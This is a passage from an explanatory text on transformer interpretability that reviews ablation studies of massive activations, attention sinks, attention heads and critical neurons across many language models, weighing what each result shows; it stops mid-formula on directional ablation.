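Some image transformers include registers, extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. Earlier researchers had proposed that registers collect information about the whole image. Sun and colleagues replaced every register's vector at every layer with its average over 10,000 images, and accuracy on a standard image-recognition benchmark changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in four models. If the registers had been collecting useful information about each image, accuracy should have fallen, so they seem to act as biases too.

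### Building the bias in from the start

If massive activations exist to supply a bias, a model with another source for the same bias shouldn't need to develop them. Sun and colleagues tested this by training versions of GPT-2 from scratch. In one version, every attention head had an extra learned key and value that didn't belong to any token. The massive activations disappeared, and the model performed as well on held-out text as a standard GPT-2. Most of the attention went to the extra key.

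The massive activations still developed with simpler additions, such as an extra key and value both fixed at zero, or an extra value vector alone. The models seemed to need both a place to send attention and a constant value to receive from it.

This experiment is better evidence for the bias account than the collapse after zeroing, because it tests a specific prediction about a model that works normally. But the result doesn't hold in every model. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, reproduced it in GPT-2 and then tried the experiment in a Llama-style model with one billion parameters. There the extra keys and values made no real difference to the largest activation, which was 1,512 with them and 1,416 without. Attention went to the extra key for a few layers and then returned to the first token. Even in GPT-2, the altered model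 did consistently worse on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, although it had performed equally well on held-out text.

### The same ablation in other models

Sun and colleagues measured the effect of zeroing massive activations in two language models from one family. Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much wider range of models. For each model, they averaged the massive activations at the first position separately from those at later positions, because the two groups differ greatly in size. The table gives some of their perplexities on WikiText.

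| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
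| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

The collapse recurs in models from several developers, but it is far from universal. Someone who tested only Llama, Mistral and the first OLMo would see it every time and might well call it a general property of language models, yet zeroing massive activations has almost no effect on OPT, Phi-4 and Falcon-2. Size and family don't reliably predict the result either. Gemma-2-2B is badly damaged, while the larger Gemma-2-9B is barely affected. In a later OLMo model, Owen and colleagues found no massive activations to remove.

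They also found no clear sign that distinguishes the vulnerable models from the others. Zeroing tended to do the most damage in models where the activations rise suddenly in the first few layers, stay flat, and fall suddenly near the end, as in LLaMA-2-7B. In Falcon-2-11B, the activations rise in several steps through the middle of the network, and zeroing them does little damage. But Gemma-7B doesn't fit this pattern, because its largest activations spike in the last layer and zeroing them is still catastrophic.

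The exact size of a collapse means little. Sun and colleagues reported infinite perplexity for LLaMA-2-7B, while Owen and colleagues reported 8,977 for the same model on the same collection of text. The experiments differed in details such as whether a special start marker came before the text. The model was ruined in both, and there is no reason to think that LLaMA-3.2-3B, at 18,441, relies on its massive activations twice as much as LLaMA-2-7B does.

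Replacing massive activations with their mean was harmless in every model in the table, including those that collapsed when the activations were zeroed. That harmlessness is a better candidate for a general finding than the collapse, which occurred in only some of the models. Where massive activations matter in these models, it is because they supply a constant.

The Gemma-3 models are a partial exception. When Owen and colleagues left out the start marker, zeroing raised Gemma-3-4B's perplexity from 8.47 to 266.79, and mean replacement still raised it to 9.00. In Gemma-3-12B, zeroing raised it from 14.35 to 15.87 and mean replacement to 14.91, so over a third of the increase remained. Massive activations in these two models also occur at ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold". The remaining increase may arise because one average for all later positions fits such a mixed group badly,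 or because the activations there carry some information about the text, and the perplexities don't show which.

Some models depend heavily on the start marker. With nothing ablated, omitting it raised perplexity from 6.40 to about 311 million in Gemma-7B and from 6.38 to 122.60 in Gemma-2-9B. The marker is the same in every text, so it carries no information about any of them. Yet omitting it harmed Gemma-2-9B far more than zeroing the model's massive activations, which raised perplexity only to 7.09. Gemma-2-9B seems to depend on having a familiar first token, but not much on the huge values there.

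### Removing the weights instead of the values

A researcher can also prevent massive activations by removing the weights that produce them. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, found the five units with the largest values in the responsible MLP layer and zeroed the weights that feed them. In Llama-3-8B, zeroing these weights, about 0.0005% of the model's parameters, raised average perplexity over three collections of text from 8.22 to 122.74. Average perplexity rose from 5.43 to 7,707 in Llama-3-70B and from 3.61 to 1,135 in the 405-billion-parameter Llama-3.1.

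Oh and colleagues also kept those five sets of weights and zeroed all the others in the same two matrices, several thousand times as many. Perplexity rose much less, to 20.95 in the 8B model, 6.89 in the 70B model and 5.81 in the 405B model. They conclude that learning during training concentrates on these few weights. The results support a narrower reading at least as well, that the layer's most important job is to write a constant on which the rest of the network depends. Weights that write such a constant can be indispensable without storing much of what the model has learned.

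Here too the damage varied between model families. Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral were highly sensitive. Mixtral, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, declined considerably after losing 50 sets of weights but didn't break down completely. Among the Phi-3 models, the damage depended on size. The Gemma-2 models lost almost nothing, even when Oh and colleagues zeroed both matrices entirely.

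That last result need not conflict with the damage that Owen and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B, because the two ablations remove different things. Owen and colleagues set the huge values to zero, whereas Oh and colleagues removed one layer's means of producing them. In Gemma-2-2B the values grow over many layers, so the other layers probably still produced most of them. Gemma-2 also normalises the output of each attention and MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream, which limits how much any one layer can add.

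### Massive activations next to attention layers

Some recent models use standard attention in only a few of their layers. The others use linear attention, which summarises the earlier text in a fixed-size memory instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that massive activations in these hybrids peak just before each standard attention layer. In the hybrids where standard attention layers are sparsest, the activations shrink again between peaks. When these layers are more frequent, the peaks merge into the long plateau seen in ordinary transformers.

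Su and colleagues removed the four largest values just before every standard attention layer in six hybrid models. Average accuracy over eleven benchmarks fell by between 21.9% and 63.6% of its normal level. As with zeroing in LLaMA2, the drop shows that the models depend on these values but gives little indication of why.

A training experiment in the same paper is more informative. Su and colleagues trained small hybrids with a single standard attention layer placed early, in the middle or late in the network. The peak always appeared immediately before that layer. This links the huge values to standard attention without ablating anything, so off-distribution states can't explain the result. The values are also unlikely to simply build up at a certain depth, because the peak moved when the layer did.

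### Which design choices produce them

Massive activations and attention sinks usually occur together. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether sinks can exist without massive activations by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and changing one design choice at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are in a model.

| Change to the standard model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
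|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each attention and MLP block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but with attention inputs normalised only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Normalisation replaced by an entry-by-entry function | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A learned gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Heads of dimension 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
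| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Changes to a model or its training can reduce either massive activations or attention sinks without much reducing the other. Extra normalisation removes most or all of the massive activations but leaves the sinks almost as common as before. Training only on positions late in the text makes the largest activation ten times larger and the sinks much rarer. The type of MLP matters less. Replacing the MLP with a single linear layer still gave a sink ratio of 58.9% and a largest activation of 688, although the large activations built up over several layers instead of appearing at once.

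The row with an entry-by-entry function bears on a disagreement about whether normalisation turns massive activations into sinks. Owen and colleagues had earlier replaced normalisation with this function, Dynamic Tanh, in their one-billion-parameter model. It squashes each entry separately, so a huge value can't shrink the others. The largest activation fell from 1,416 to 47, but attention still concentrated on a few tokens, though less strongly. Owen and colleagues took this as a challenge to the idea that normalisation produces sinks in this way.

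Sun, Canziani and colleagues obtained a similar result but interpret it differently. In their view, normalisation does connect the two phenomena in standard models, but a model trained without it learns another way to make the first token a sink. This interpretation seems better, since the way standard models produce a sink need not be the only possible one, but it is incomplete because they don't explain the other way in detail.

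Sinks seem to substitute for a gate, which multiplies a head's output by a learned amount that depends on the current token's state and so can reduce that output directly. The sinks nearly vanished with such gates, but the sink ratio stayed at about 42% with gates that couldn't respond to the current state. The training-position result also fits this explanation if heads use sinks to ignore distant text when predicting from nearby words, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose.

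These experiments ablate a design choice before training rather than an activation afterwards. A standard Llama model collapses without its massive activations because its later layers learned to rely on them, but a model that never developed them can predict text just as well. The collapse therefore does not establish that massive activations perform a computation that transformers need to model language.

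The results also make it harder to say what counts as the corresponding part in another model. The network whose largest activation is 92 has nothing that meets the definition of a massive activation, yet its heads use sinks about as much as those in standard networks. A researcher who tried to replicate the zeroing result there would find no values to remove and might report that the mechanism is absent, even though the network produces the same sinks in another way. The network with an activation of 38,470 has few sinks, so if zeroing that activation made the model collapse, the cause couldn't be the same as in LLaMA2 unless those few sinks were unusually important.

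## Two published claims that rest on removing massive activations

Zeroing massive activations can ruin a model by removing a constant that its later layers depend on, so a lower score afterwards is weak evidence about what the activations do. Two recent papers nonetheless draw causal conclusions from removing them, one about resistance to adversarial attack and the other about attention sinks. Each reports the same pattern across several models and has evidence besides the ablation.

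### Massive activations and adversarial robustness

An adversarial attack makes a small, carefully chosen change to a model's input to change its output. In 2024, Humayun and colleagues found that many networks become harder to attack only long after their accuracy has stopped improving. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) connects this late gain to massive activations.

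Their argument concerns neurons that output zero until their input crosses a threshold. A neuron with weights w and bias b switches on at the boundary where w · x + b = 0, and a state x lies at a distance from that boundary of

|w · x + b| / ‖w‖

Suppose w is (0.6, 0.8) and b is 0. The state (0.5, −0.3) is 0.06 from the boundary, so a small change to it can switch the neuron. If the first entry is 100 instead of 0.5, the distance is 59.76. The network computes a single linear function plus a constant between boundaries, so its behaviour is simple around any state far from all the boundaries.

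During training, the boundaries move away from the data, a process Humayun and colleagues call region migration. Fahradyan and colleagues claim that massive activations are the "mechanistic cause" of this migration. They mostly make a weaker claim about robustness, that it occurs together with massive activations, but they also present their ablation as evidence that massive activations play a mechanistic role in robustness.

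Much of their evidence comes from observing networks during training. As massive activations grew, the boundaries near the data became sparser and the networks became harder to attack. This happened in a small classifier of handwritten digits, in larger image models, in a GPT model trained on Shakespeare, and in the Pythia language models. These runs involved no ablation, so damage from ablation can't explain the pattern, but many other things also change during training.

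Fahradyan and colleagues tested for causation by zeroing the largest activations in three trained models, including ViT Tiny, a small image transformer. In the table, consistency is the share of predictions that an attack leaves unchanged, whether or not they were correct. Local complexity is the number of neurons that switch on or off within a small neighbourhood of an input.

| Model | Activations zeroed | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
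|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | None | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| ViT Tiny | Largest 4 | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| ViT Tiny | Random 4 | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| GPT | None | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| GPT | Largest 4 | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| GPT | Random 4 | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
| Pythia-160M | None | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483 |
| Pythia-160M | Largest 6 | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,256 |
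| Pythia-160M | Random 6 | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,518 |

Fahradyan and colleagues chose consistency because the ablation lowers ordinary accuracy. A model that starts with fewer correct answers would automatically have lower accuracy under attack. Consistency avoids that problem, but it doesn't rule out general damage.

### Why a damaged model is easier to flip

A prediction's margin is the score of the model's chosen answer minus the score of the runner-up. An attack changes the answer if it can shift the scores by more than the margin. Suppose an attack can shift them by 1, and five predictions have margins of 0.5, 1.2, 1.6, 2.4 and 4. Four of the five predictions stay the same, so consistency is 80%.

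Now suppose an ablation halves every margin without changing how far the attack can shift the scores. The margins become 0.25, 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 2, and only two predictions stay the same under attack. Consistency halves to 40%, but accuracy doesn't change, because without an attack the model still gives the same five answers. An ablation that lowers ViT Tiny's accuracy by 12.5 points has probably also shrunk many margins without reversing them.

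The models that lost more accuracy also lost more consistency, as general damage would predict. ViT Tiny lost 17% of its accuracy and 45% of its consistency, Pythia-160M lost 49% and 85%, and GPT lost 59% and 97%. But three models are a small sample, and an ablation that removed a real protection could produce the same ordering. Pythia-160M also adds little evidence, because an attack already flipped over 93% of its predictions before the ablation.

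The random ablations don't help decide between the two readings. They changed accuracy by less than 0.7 points, so they show only that an almost undamaged model is about as consistent as an intact one. Fahradyan and colleagues did not compare the model without massive activations with one equally damaged in some other way. A researcher could do this by ablating other parts of ViT Tiny until its accuracy fell to about 59%, and then attacking it. If consistency fell to about 22% again, general damage would be enough to explain the result. If it stayed well above that, massive activations would seem to play a specific role in protecting the model.

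They did not try mean replacement either, although they cite the finding of Sun and colleagues that it leaves performance almost unchanged. If only accuracy recovered, lost accuracy could not explain the lost consistency, but both their theory and the general-damage reading predict that consistency would recover too. Their theory predicts this because it attributes the protection to the activations' size, which mean replacement preserves. A better test might set the activations to several constants, such as half or twice their mean, and compare consistency among the settings that leave accuracy normal. The theory predicts that larger constants should make the model harder to attack.

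It is also unclear whether mean replacement would be harmless in these models. In the LLaMA2 models, massive activations occur at one or two tokens, but in this GPT model and the Pythia models the large values occur at every token. Sun and colleagues call entries that are large at most tokens outlier features and treat them as a separate phenomenon. They found 35 such features in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B combined, none of them in an entry that contained massive activations. In the digit classifier of Fahradyan and colleagues, which entries become large depends on the digit in the image, so an average over all images would erase information about the digit. The ablations may therefore not have removed the same thing from each network.

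### The evidence from local complexity

The rise in local complexity is better evidence for the theory than the fall in consistency. Fahradyan and colleagues predicted this rise, and local complexity went up by about 30% in ViT Tiny and Pythia-160M and nearly quadrupled in GPT. In the digit classifier, they zeroed the dominant activation in the input to the last layer and counted the regions between boundaries in a two-dimensional slice of the input space. The count rose from 3,083 to 4,558, and smaller reductions of the same activation had milder effects.

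They also prove that a large enough activation keeps a state away from every boundary, provided that every neuron gives that activation enough weight. This condition is demanding. A neuron with equal weights on 1,000 entries meets it only if the activation is more than about 32 times the length of the rest of the vector, and a neuron that gives the activation zero weight never meets it. When the condition fails, boundaries may still recede, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

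The proof also leaves out attention and normalisation, as Fahradyan and colleagues acknowledge. Normalisation gives every vector roughly the same length, so in a transformer a huge entry can't push the normalised state arbitrarily far from a boundary. But when one entry is huge, normalisation shrinks the others and would shrink any disturbance in them too. Zeroing the huge entry would remove that shrinkage, which could make the model easier to attack and raise its local complexity.

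That would be a real effect on robustness, though not quite the one in the proof. We can't distinguish either effect from general damage without knowing how local complexity changes in a model that has lost as much accuracy for another reason, which the paper doesn't report.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models that predicted text normally with far smaller activations. Comparing these with standard models would test the claim without damaging a network. If massive activations are protective, the models with smaller activations should be easier to attack.

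### Massive activations, sinks and compression

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, claim that massive activations cause both attention sinks and compression valleys, which researchers had studied separately. A compression valley is a run of middle layers in which the token vectors of a text lie mostly along a few directions.

To measure compression, they stack the token vectors as the rows of a matrix and compute its singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. The share of the matrix's total squared length that lies along direction j is

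pⱼ = σⱼ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

and the entropy is −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ. Entropy is zero if all the vectors lie along one direction, and it is highest if they spread evenly over all directions.

One very long vector is enough to make the entropy low. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that

p₁ ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)

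where α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the other vectors align with the first. Suppose a text has 100 tokens and the first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others. Then M is 10,000 in units where R is 99, and at least 99% of the total lies along one direction even if α is 0.

No such theorem covers attention sinks, so the evidence for that half of the claim is experimental. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tracked six models on about 7,500 maths problems. They measured the sink rate, which is the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention on average. From one layer to the next, changes in the length of the first token's vector had a correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy, but only 0.58 with changes in the sink rate.

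Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues then tested causation by removing what an MLP layer adds to the first token's vector, in the layers where massive activations arise. They left the attention output and the other tokens alone. In LLaMA3 8B, removing the first MLP layer's contribution was enough to keep the first token's vector within twice the length of the others, instead of growing to about a hundred times their length. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the sink rate, normally between 0.85 and 1, was 0 throughout the network. They conclude that this confirms causality.

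### Why general damage is a weaker explanation here

Almost any disturbance can make a model less accurate, but there is no general reason to expect one to raise entropy and abolish sinks. A damaged network might instead squeeze its token vectors closer together or concentrate its attention on another token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' theory predicts that removing massive activations will raise entropy and abolish sinks, and both happened in LLaMA3 8B.

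The ablation changes only the first token's vector, so in the next attention layer every other token has the same query and key as in the intact model. If a sink disappears in that layer, the change at the first token must have caused it. This inference doesn't extend to later layers, because by then the altered attention outputs have reached the other tokens too.

The entropy result is less impressive than it looks. The long vector guaranteed low entropy, so removing it was likely to raise entropy unless something else also compressed the representation. The measure also includes the first token. Repeating the calculation without that token would show whether the model compresses the text or only has one very long vector in the matrix.

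The ablation in LLaMA3 8B also can't show that sinks and compression depend on the same property of the massive activations, because it shortens the vector and changes the first token's key at the same time. Compression follows from the vector's length alone, whereas a sink depends on the key, and therefore on which entries are huge. If a researcher moved the huge values to other entries, the length would stay the same and the theorem would still guarantee compression, but the key would change and the sinks might well vanish.

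Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report neither perplexity after the ablation nor a control that removes a randomly chosen MLP contribution. LLaMA3 8B probably predicts text badly without its massive activations, as it did when Oh and colleagues removed a few of the weights that produce them. Poor predictions would make it hard to use the ablated model to find out what sinks and compression are good for, though they would not refute the claim that massive activations cause sinks.

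### The other models

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues observed massive activations, sinks and compression together in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, but reported the ablation in only three models. In Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M, massive activations arise in more than one stage. Removing one stage reduced compression, and removing all stages eliminated it, which required ablating two MLP layers in Qwen2 7B and four in Pythia 410M.

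The sinks responded less consistently than the compression did. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that, in some cases, sinks persisted after the compression had gone. When they capped the largest value of the massive activation at various levels in Pythia 410M, lower caps raised entropy and tended to weaken the sinks, though the effect on sinks was less predictable. Their list of contributions claims that removing massive activations eliminates compression and "reduces" sinks, which fits the evidence better than the stronger wording they use for LLaMA3 8B. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* also describes intervening at the layer where massive activations arise, which weakened the sinks without removing them.

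Gemma 7B reaches a similar state in a different way. Its token vectors are long from the start, and the model shortens all of them except the first. No MLP layer makes the first token's vector long, so a researcher could not repeat the LLaMA3 ablation on Gemma 7B in the same form.

Massive activations and sinks also moved in opposite directions when Sun, Canziani and colleagues kept their standard design and changed only the training. With twice as much training data, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848, but the sink ratio rose from 46.0% to 63.3%. When they switched off weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, the largest activation rose to 12,275 and the sink ratio fell to 33.8%. They suggest that once an activation is large enough to dominate normalisation, further growth adds little to the sinks.

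*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports a similar separation in small pilot models. A gate on attention cut the average largest activation from 74.9 to 36.2, while the attention going to sinks fell by 17%, within the variation between training runs. These activations are too small to count as massive by the usual definition, so the result is only suggestive. Massive activations could still cause the sinks in LLaMA3 8B, since other networks may produce sinks in other ways.

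*Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment that produced massive activations instead of removing them. In a Llama-based model for speech recognition, rotating an ordinary token's vector towards the direction of the first token's vector produced a sink and massive activations at the ordinary token's position. General damage is a poor explanation, because it would be unlikely to create a sink at the position the researchers chose. But the sink and the massive activations appeared together, so the rotation may have caused each of them separately.

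### What agreement across models adds to each claim

Consistency fell in all three models that Fahradyan and colleagues ablated. It would probably also have fallen if the ablation had merely damaged the models, so the same result in a fourth or fifth model would do little to distinguish between the explanations. A control matched on lost accuracy would be more informative, even in ViT Tiny alone. Their results for local complexity deserve more weight, because local complexity rose in all three models and no theorem guaranteed that it would rise in a transformer.

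The compression results of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues agree across models because their theorem applies to any matrix with one very long row, so the results could hardly have differed among models with massive activations at the first token. Sinks could vary between models, and to some extent they did. The ablation gives good reason to think that sinks in LLaMA3 8B depend on what the first MLP layer writes at the first token, but the exceptions count against extending the claim to every model with massive activations.

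## Heads, neurons and directions whose removal does general damage

Replacing massive activations with their mean is harmless in most models because these values hardly vary. Mean replacement protects much less against general damage when a part carries information that varies from text to text and that most tasks use. Attention heads in a model's first layers are an example.

### Attention heads

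Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested whether the same kinds of attention head perform the same tasks in three language models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Each uses about a billion parameters on any one token. There were four tasks:

- Indirect object identification, the task with Anna, Tom and the keys.
- Greater-than, in which the model continues a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17" with a later number.
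- Successor sequences, in which it continues a series such as "Monday Tuesday Wednesday Thursday Friday".
- Variable binding, in which it completes a prompt such as "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in".

For each task, Xu selected heads whose attention followed a pattern that the task seems to require, and mean-ablated them together. For the greater-than task, these were the five heads that attended most strongly from the end of the prompt to the starting year. For three of the four tasks, Xu also reports a control that ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers, with ten random draws. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for two of those three tasks.

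| Task | Model | Five selected heads | Five random heads, mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor | OLMo | −80.5 | −57.5 (18.1) |
| Successor | Pythia | −38.1 | −21.0 (29.5) |
| Successor | OLMoE | −1.7 | −21.3 (31.7) |
| Greater-than | Pythia | −68.6 | 0.0 (0.0) |
| Greater-than | OLMo | −0.6 | 0.0 (0.0) |
| Greater-than | OLMoE | −4.6 | 0.0 (0.1) |

In the first row, removing five heads reduced OLMo's accuracy on successor sequences from 80.5% to zero, but removing five random heads from the same layer did over 70% as much damage. Without that control, shown in the last column, the result would look much stronger. The real gap between the two ablations may be larger than the measured 23 points, because accuracy could not fall below zero.

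All five of OLMo's selected heads lie in its first layer. According to Xu, this layer does essential processing of the input, so removing any five of its heads is destructive. One of the selected heads puts 98% of its attention on the current token, so its output depends almost entirely on what that token is. This output works much like an addition to the token's own vector and is available to every later layer. At least two other heads in the layer attend mainly to the previous token, which a model must do to recognise words that span several tokens.

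Mean ablation doesn't solve this problem, because it replaces a head's output with the same average over days, months, ordinals and numbers whether the input is "Tuesday" or "17". A model that has lost some of the information distinguishing these inputs will be worse at continuing a series, and probably also at grammar, translation and arithmetic.

Pythia's selected heads are spread over five layers, none of them the first, so Xu's explanation doesn't cover its result. The random draws there ranged from a loss of 73 points to a gain of 1. Some draws may have included a few heads in those layers that matter a great deal. Xu found that ablating Pythia's previous-token heads, which lie in some of the same layers, lowered performance on this task by 28 points. Xu's original single random draw had lowered it by only 3.4 points, which made ablating the selected heads look eleven times as harmful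 as ablating random ones. After ten draws, ablating the selected heads looked less than twice as harmful, and at least one random set had done more damage.

The greater-than result in Pythia is much better. The selected heads again come from five different layers, but removing random heads from those layers had no effect on accuracy. The selected heads clearly matter more than their neighbours, though they may also matter for other tasks. Two of the five were also among the heads that Xu selected for successor sequences. One of these two was also selected for variable binding, and removing it made the model more accurate on that task.

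### Twelve combinations of task and model

Xu also ablated heads of several general types in each model. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one. Name-mover heads attend from the end of the prompt to the correct name, and S-inhibition heads attend to the repeated name and make the model less likely to output it. The next table gives the main result Xu lists for each task and model, with the change in accuracy in points.

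| Task | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Previous-token heads, −82 | S-inhibition heads, −32 | Name-mover heads, −18 |
| Greater-than | Heads selected for the task, −69 | Accuracy almost unchanged | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Successor | Heads selected for the task, −38; previous-token heads, −28 | Heads selected for the task, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
| Variable binding | Heads selected for the task, +37 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

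Xu seems to go slightly too far in concluding that no two of the twelve cells share a primary cause at a comparable effect size. In variable binding, ablating previous-token heads lowered OLMo's accuracy by 32.0 points from 79.0 and OLMoE's by 37.6 from 91.0, a loss of about 41% in both. Xu also requires a primary cause to have at least three times the effect of random heads, but the heads selected for successor sequences fall short of that in both Pythia and OLMo.

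The broader point holds despite these objections. On indirect object identification, ablating previous-token heads nearly destroyed Pythia's performance but raised accuracy by 6 points in OLMo and 26 points in OLMoE. All three models prefer the right name to the wrong one on almost every prompt, so they reach the same behaviour with different heads. Each model is also a single training run. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), which introduced Xu's procedure, found that the relevant heads differed even across six training runs of the same small model.

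Previous-token heads were the main cause in OLMoE for three of the four tasks. Xu suggests that models like OLMoE, which send each token through only some of their MLP blocks, may build many tasks on top of these heads. If so, ablating them in another such model would make it fail at several unrelated tasks, and a researcher who tested only one of those tasks could mistake the heads for that task's mechanism.

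Accuracy can also hide an effect. Ablating the heads selected for the greater-than task in OLMo reduced the average gap between the scores of right and wrong answers by 1.98, from about 5. But OLMo still got nearly all the answers right, and its accuracy fell by only 0.6 points.

### When removing attention sinks helps

Ablating the five heads selected for variable binding raised Pythia's accuracy on the task from 49.0% to 86.4%, and ablating any one of them alone raised it by 13 to 23 points. General damage can't explain these improvements. Four of the five heads are mainly attention sinks.

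Besides suppressing irrelevant words, the ablation must have changed Pythia's preference between the two cities on at least 13% of prompts. Before the ablation, Pythia ranked the right city above the wrong one on 73.2% of prompts, so suppressing all other words could have raised accuracy to 73.2% at most.

Xu suggests that these heads had been adding a sink signal that competed with the real computation. This fits poorly with mean ablation, which keeps a head's constant output and therefore most of what a sink usually contributes. The part of the output that varies probably caused the harm. On these prompts the heads gave 30% to 40% of their attention to the right city and 20% to 34% to the wrong one, so they may have been promoting both cities.

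In OLMo, the five heads selected for variable binding are all mainly sinks, but ablating them one at a time had different effects. Three of the ablations lowered accuracy, by 6, 10 and 17 points, one raised it by 13 points, and one had almost no effect. Xu then repeated the selection with sinks excluded. Ablating the five newly selected heads lowered accuracy by 16.2 points in Pythia but by only 0.8 points in OLMo, because the exclusion had removed the heads the task depended on in OLMo.

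Xu acknowledges that Pythia provides the only clear case of heads that hinder a task. Still, the comparison shows that removing the sinks is not the same experiment in every model. A head that mostly attends to the first token can also do other things, which differ from head to head.

### Neurons that can disable a whole model

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would ruin each one. They ran a model on one 30-token text, added random noise to the token vectors 100 times, and ranked the neurons by the average absolute change in their values. They then zeroed the top-ranked neuron, then the top two, and so on, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

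Zeroing between 3 and 45 neurons was enough to raise perplexity tenfold. In Gemma-7B, zeroing three neurons raised perplexity on WikiText from 9.98 to about 6 × 10²¹. In Qwen2.5-32B, zeroing 45 raised it only from 7.40 to 101. Because the search continues until perplexity rises tenfold, the finding is how few neurons that took, in models that have tens of millions of them or more by Qin and colleagues' count.

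Qin and colleagues claim that these neurons control core language functions rather than any particular task. In the three largest models, zeroing them reduced scores to exactly zero on seven benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. This is good evidence of general damage, but it doesn't show that the neurons perform core language functions, because a model that has lost a constant that its later layers depend on would also fail every benchmark. And since every score is zero, the results can't show whether some abilities rely on these neurons more than others.

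Most of the neurons are entries in the output of an MLP's second matrix, the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream, rather than values just after the non-linear function. Massive activations enter the residual stream at the same place. They also tend to rank higher, because a value of 2,500 can change far more than a value of 0.2 when noise disrupts the input. Qin and colleagues leave open whether their neurons are connected to attention sinks.

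One of their own experiments suggests a connection. Instead of zeroing the neurons, they multiplied their values by various factors and measured perplexity:

| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.81 | 126.33 |
| −5 | 189.28 | 401.31 |

Multiplying each value by −1 moves it twice as far as zeroing does and reverses any information in its sign, yet it did far less damage. The later layers seem to depend much more on these values being large than on their being correct.

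Normalisation could partly explain this. The divisor depends on the squares of the entries, so reversing a sign leaves it unchanged, while zeroing a huge entry shrinks the divisor and inflates every other entry. Halving the massive activations in the earlier LLaMA2-7B example would also halve the divisor, so the two normalised values would still be about 55.1 and −32.5. This fits the small effect of the factor 0.5, but it doesn't explain why a factor of 0.3 ruined both models.

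Qin and colleagues argue that their neurons are not merely unusually large values. Their evidence for this is mixed:

- They found the same collapse at three levels of numerical precision. This rules out rounding errors, but it says nothing about whether the model depends on huge values.
- They report that zeroing the neurons changed the normalisation values by exactly zero in every layer. That is hard to believe of a model whose output has collapsed, unless they recorded the learned weights of the normalisation, which no ablation of activations would change.
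- They zeroed up to 1,000 neurons with the largest activations, and this did much less harm than zeroing the few neurons found by their own method. This is their best evidence, and it does count against the simplest version of the massive-activation account.

Qin and colleagues also tested every subset of the four neurons they had found in Llama-3.2-1B. Zeroing any three raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 24.9, but zeroing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. They take this to mean that the neurons work together as a circuit. The four might equally be substitutes for one another, any one of which can supply most of what the later layers need. Either way, ablating the neurons one at a time would not have shown that any of them mattered.

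### How much a directional ablation removes

Directional ablation subtracts (h · v)v, a vector of length |h · v|, from an activation vector h. The share of the squared length of h that it removes is

(h · v)² / ‖h‖²

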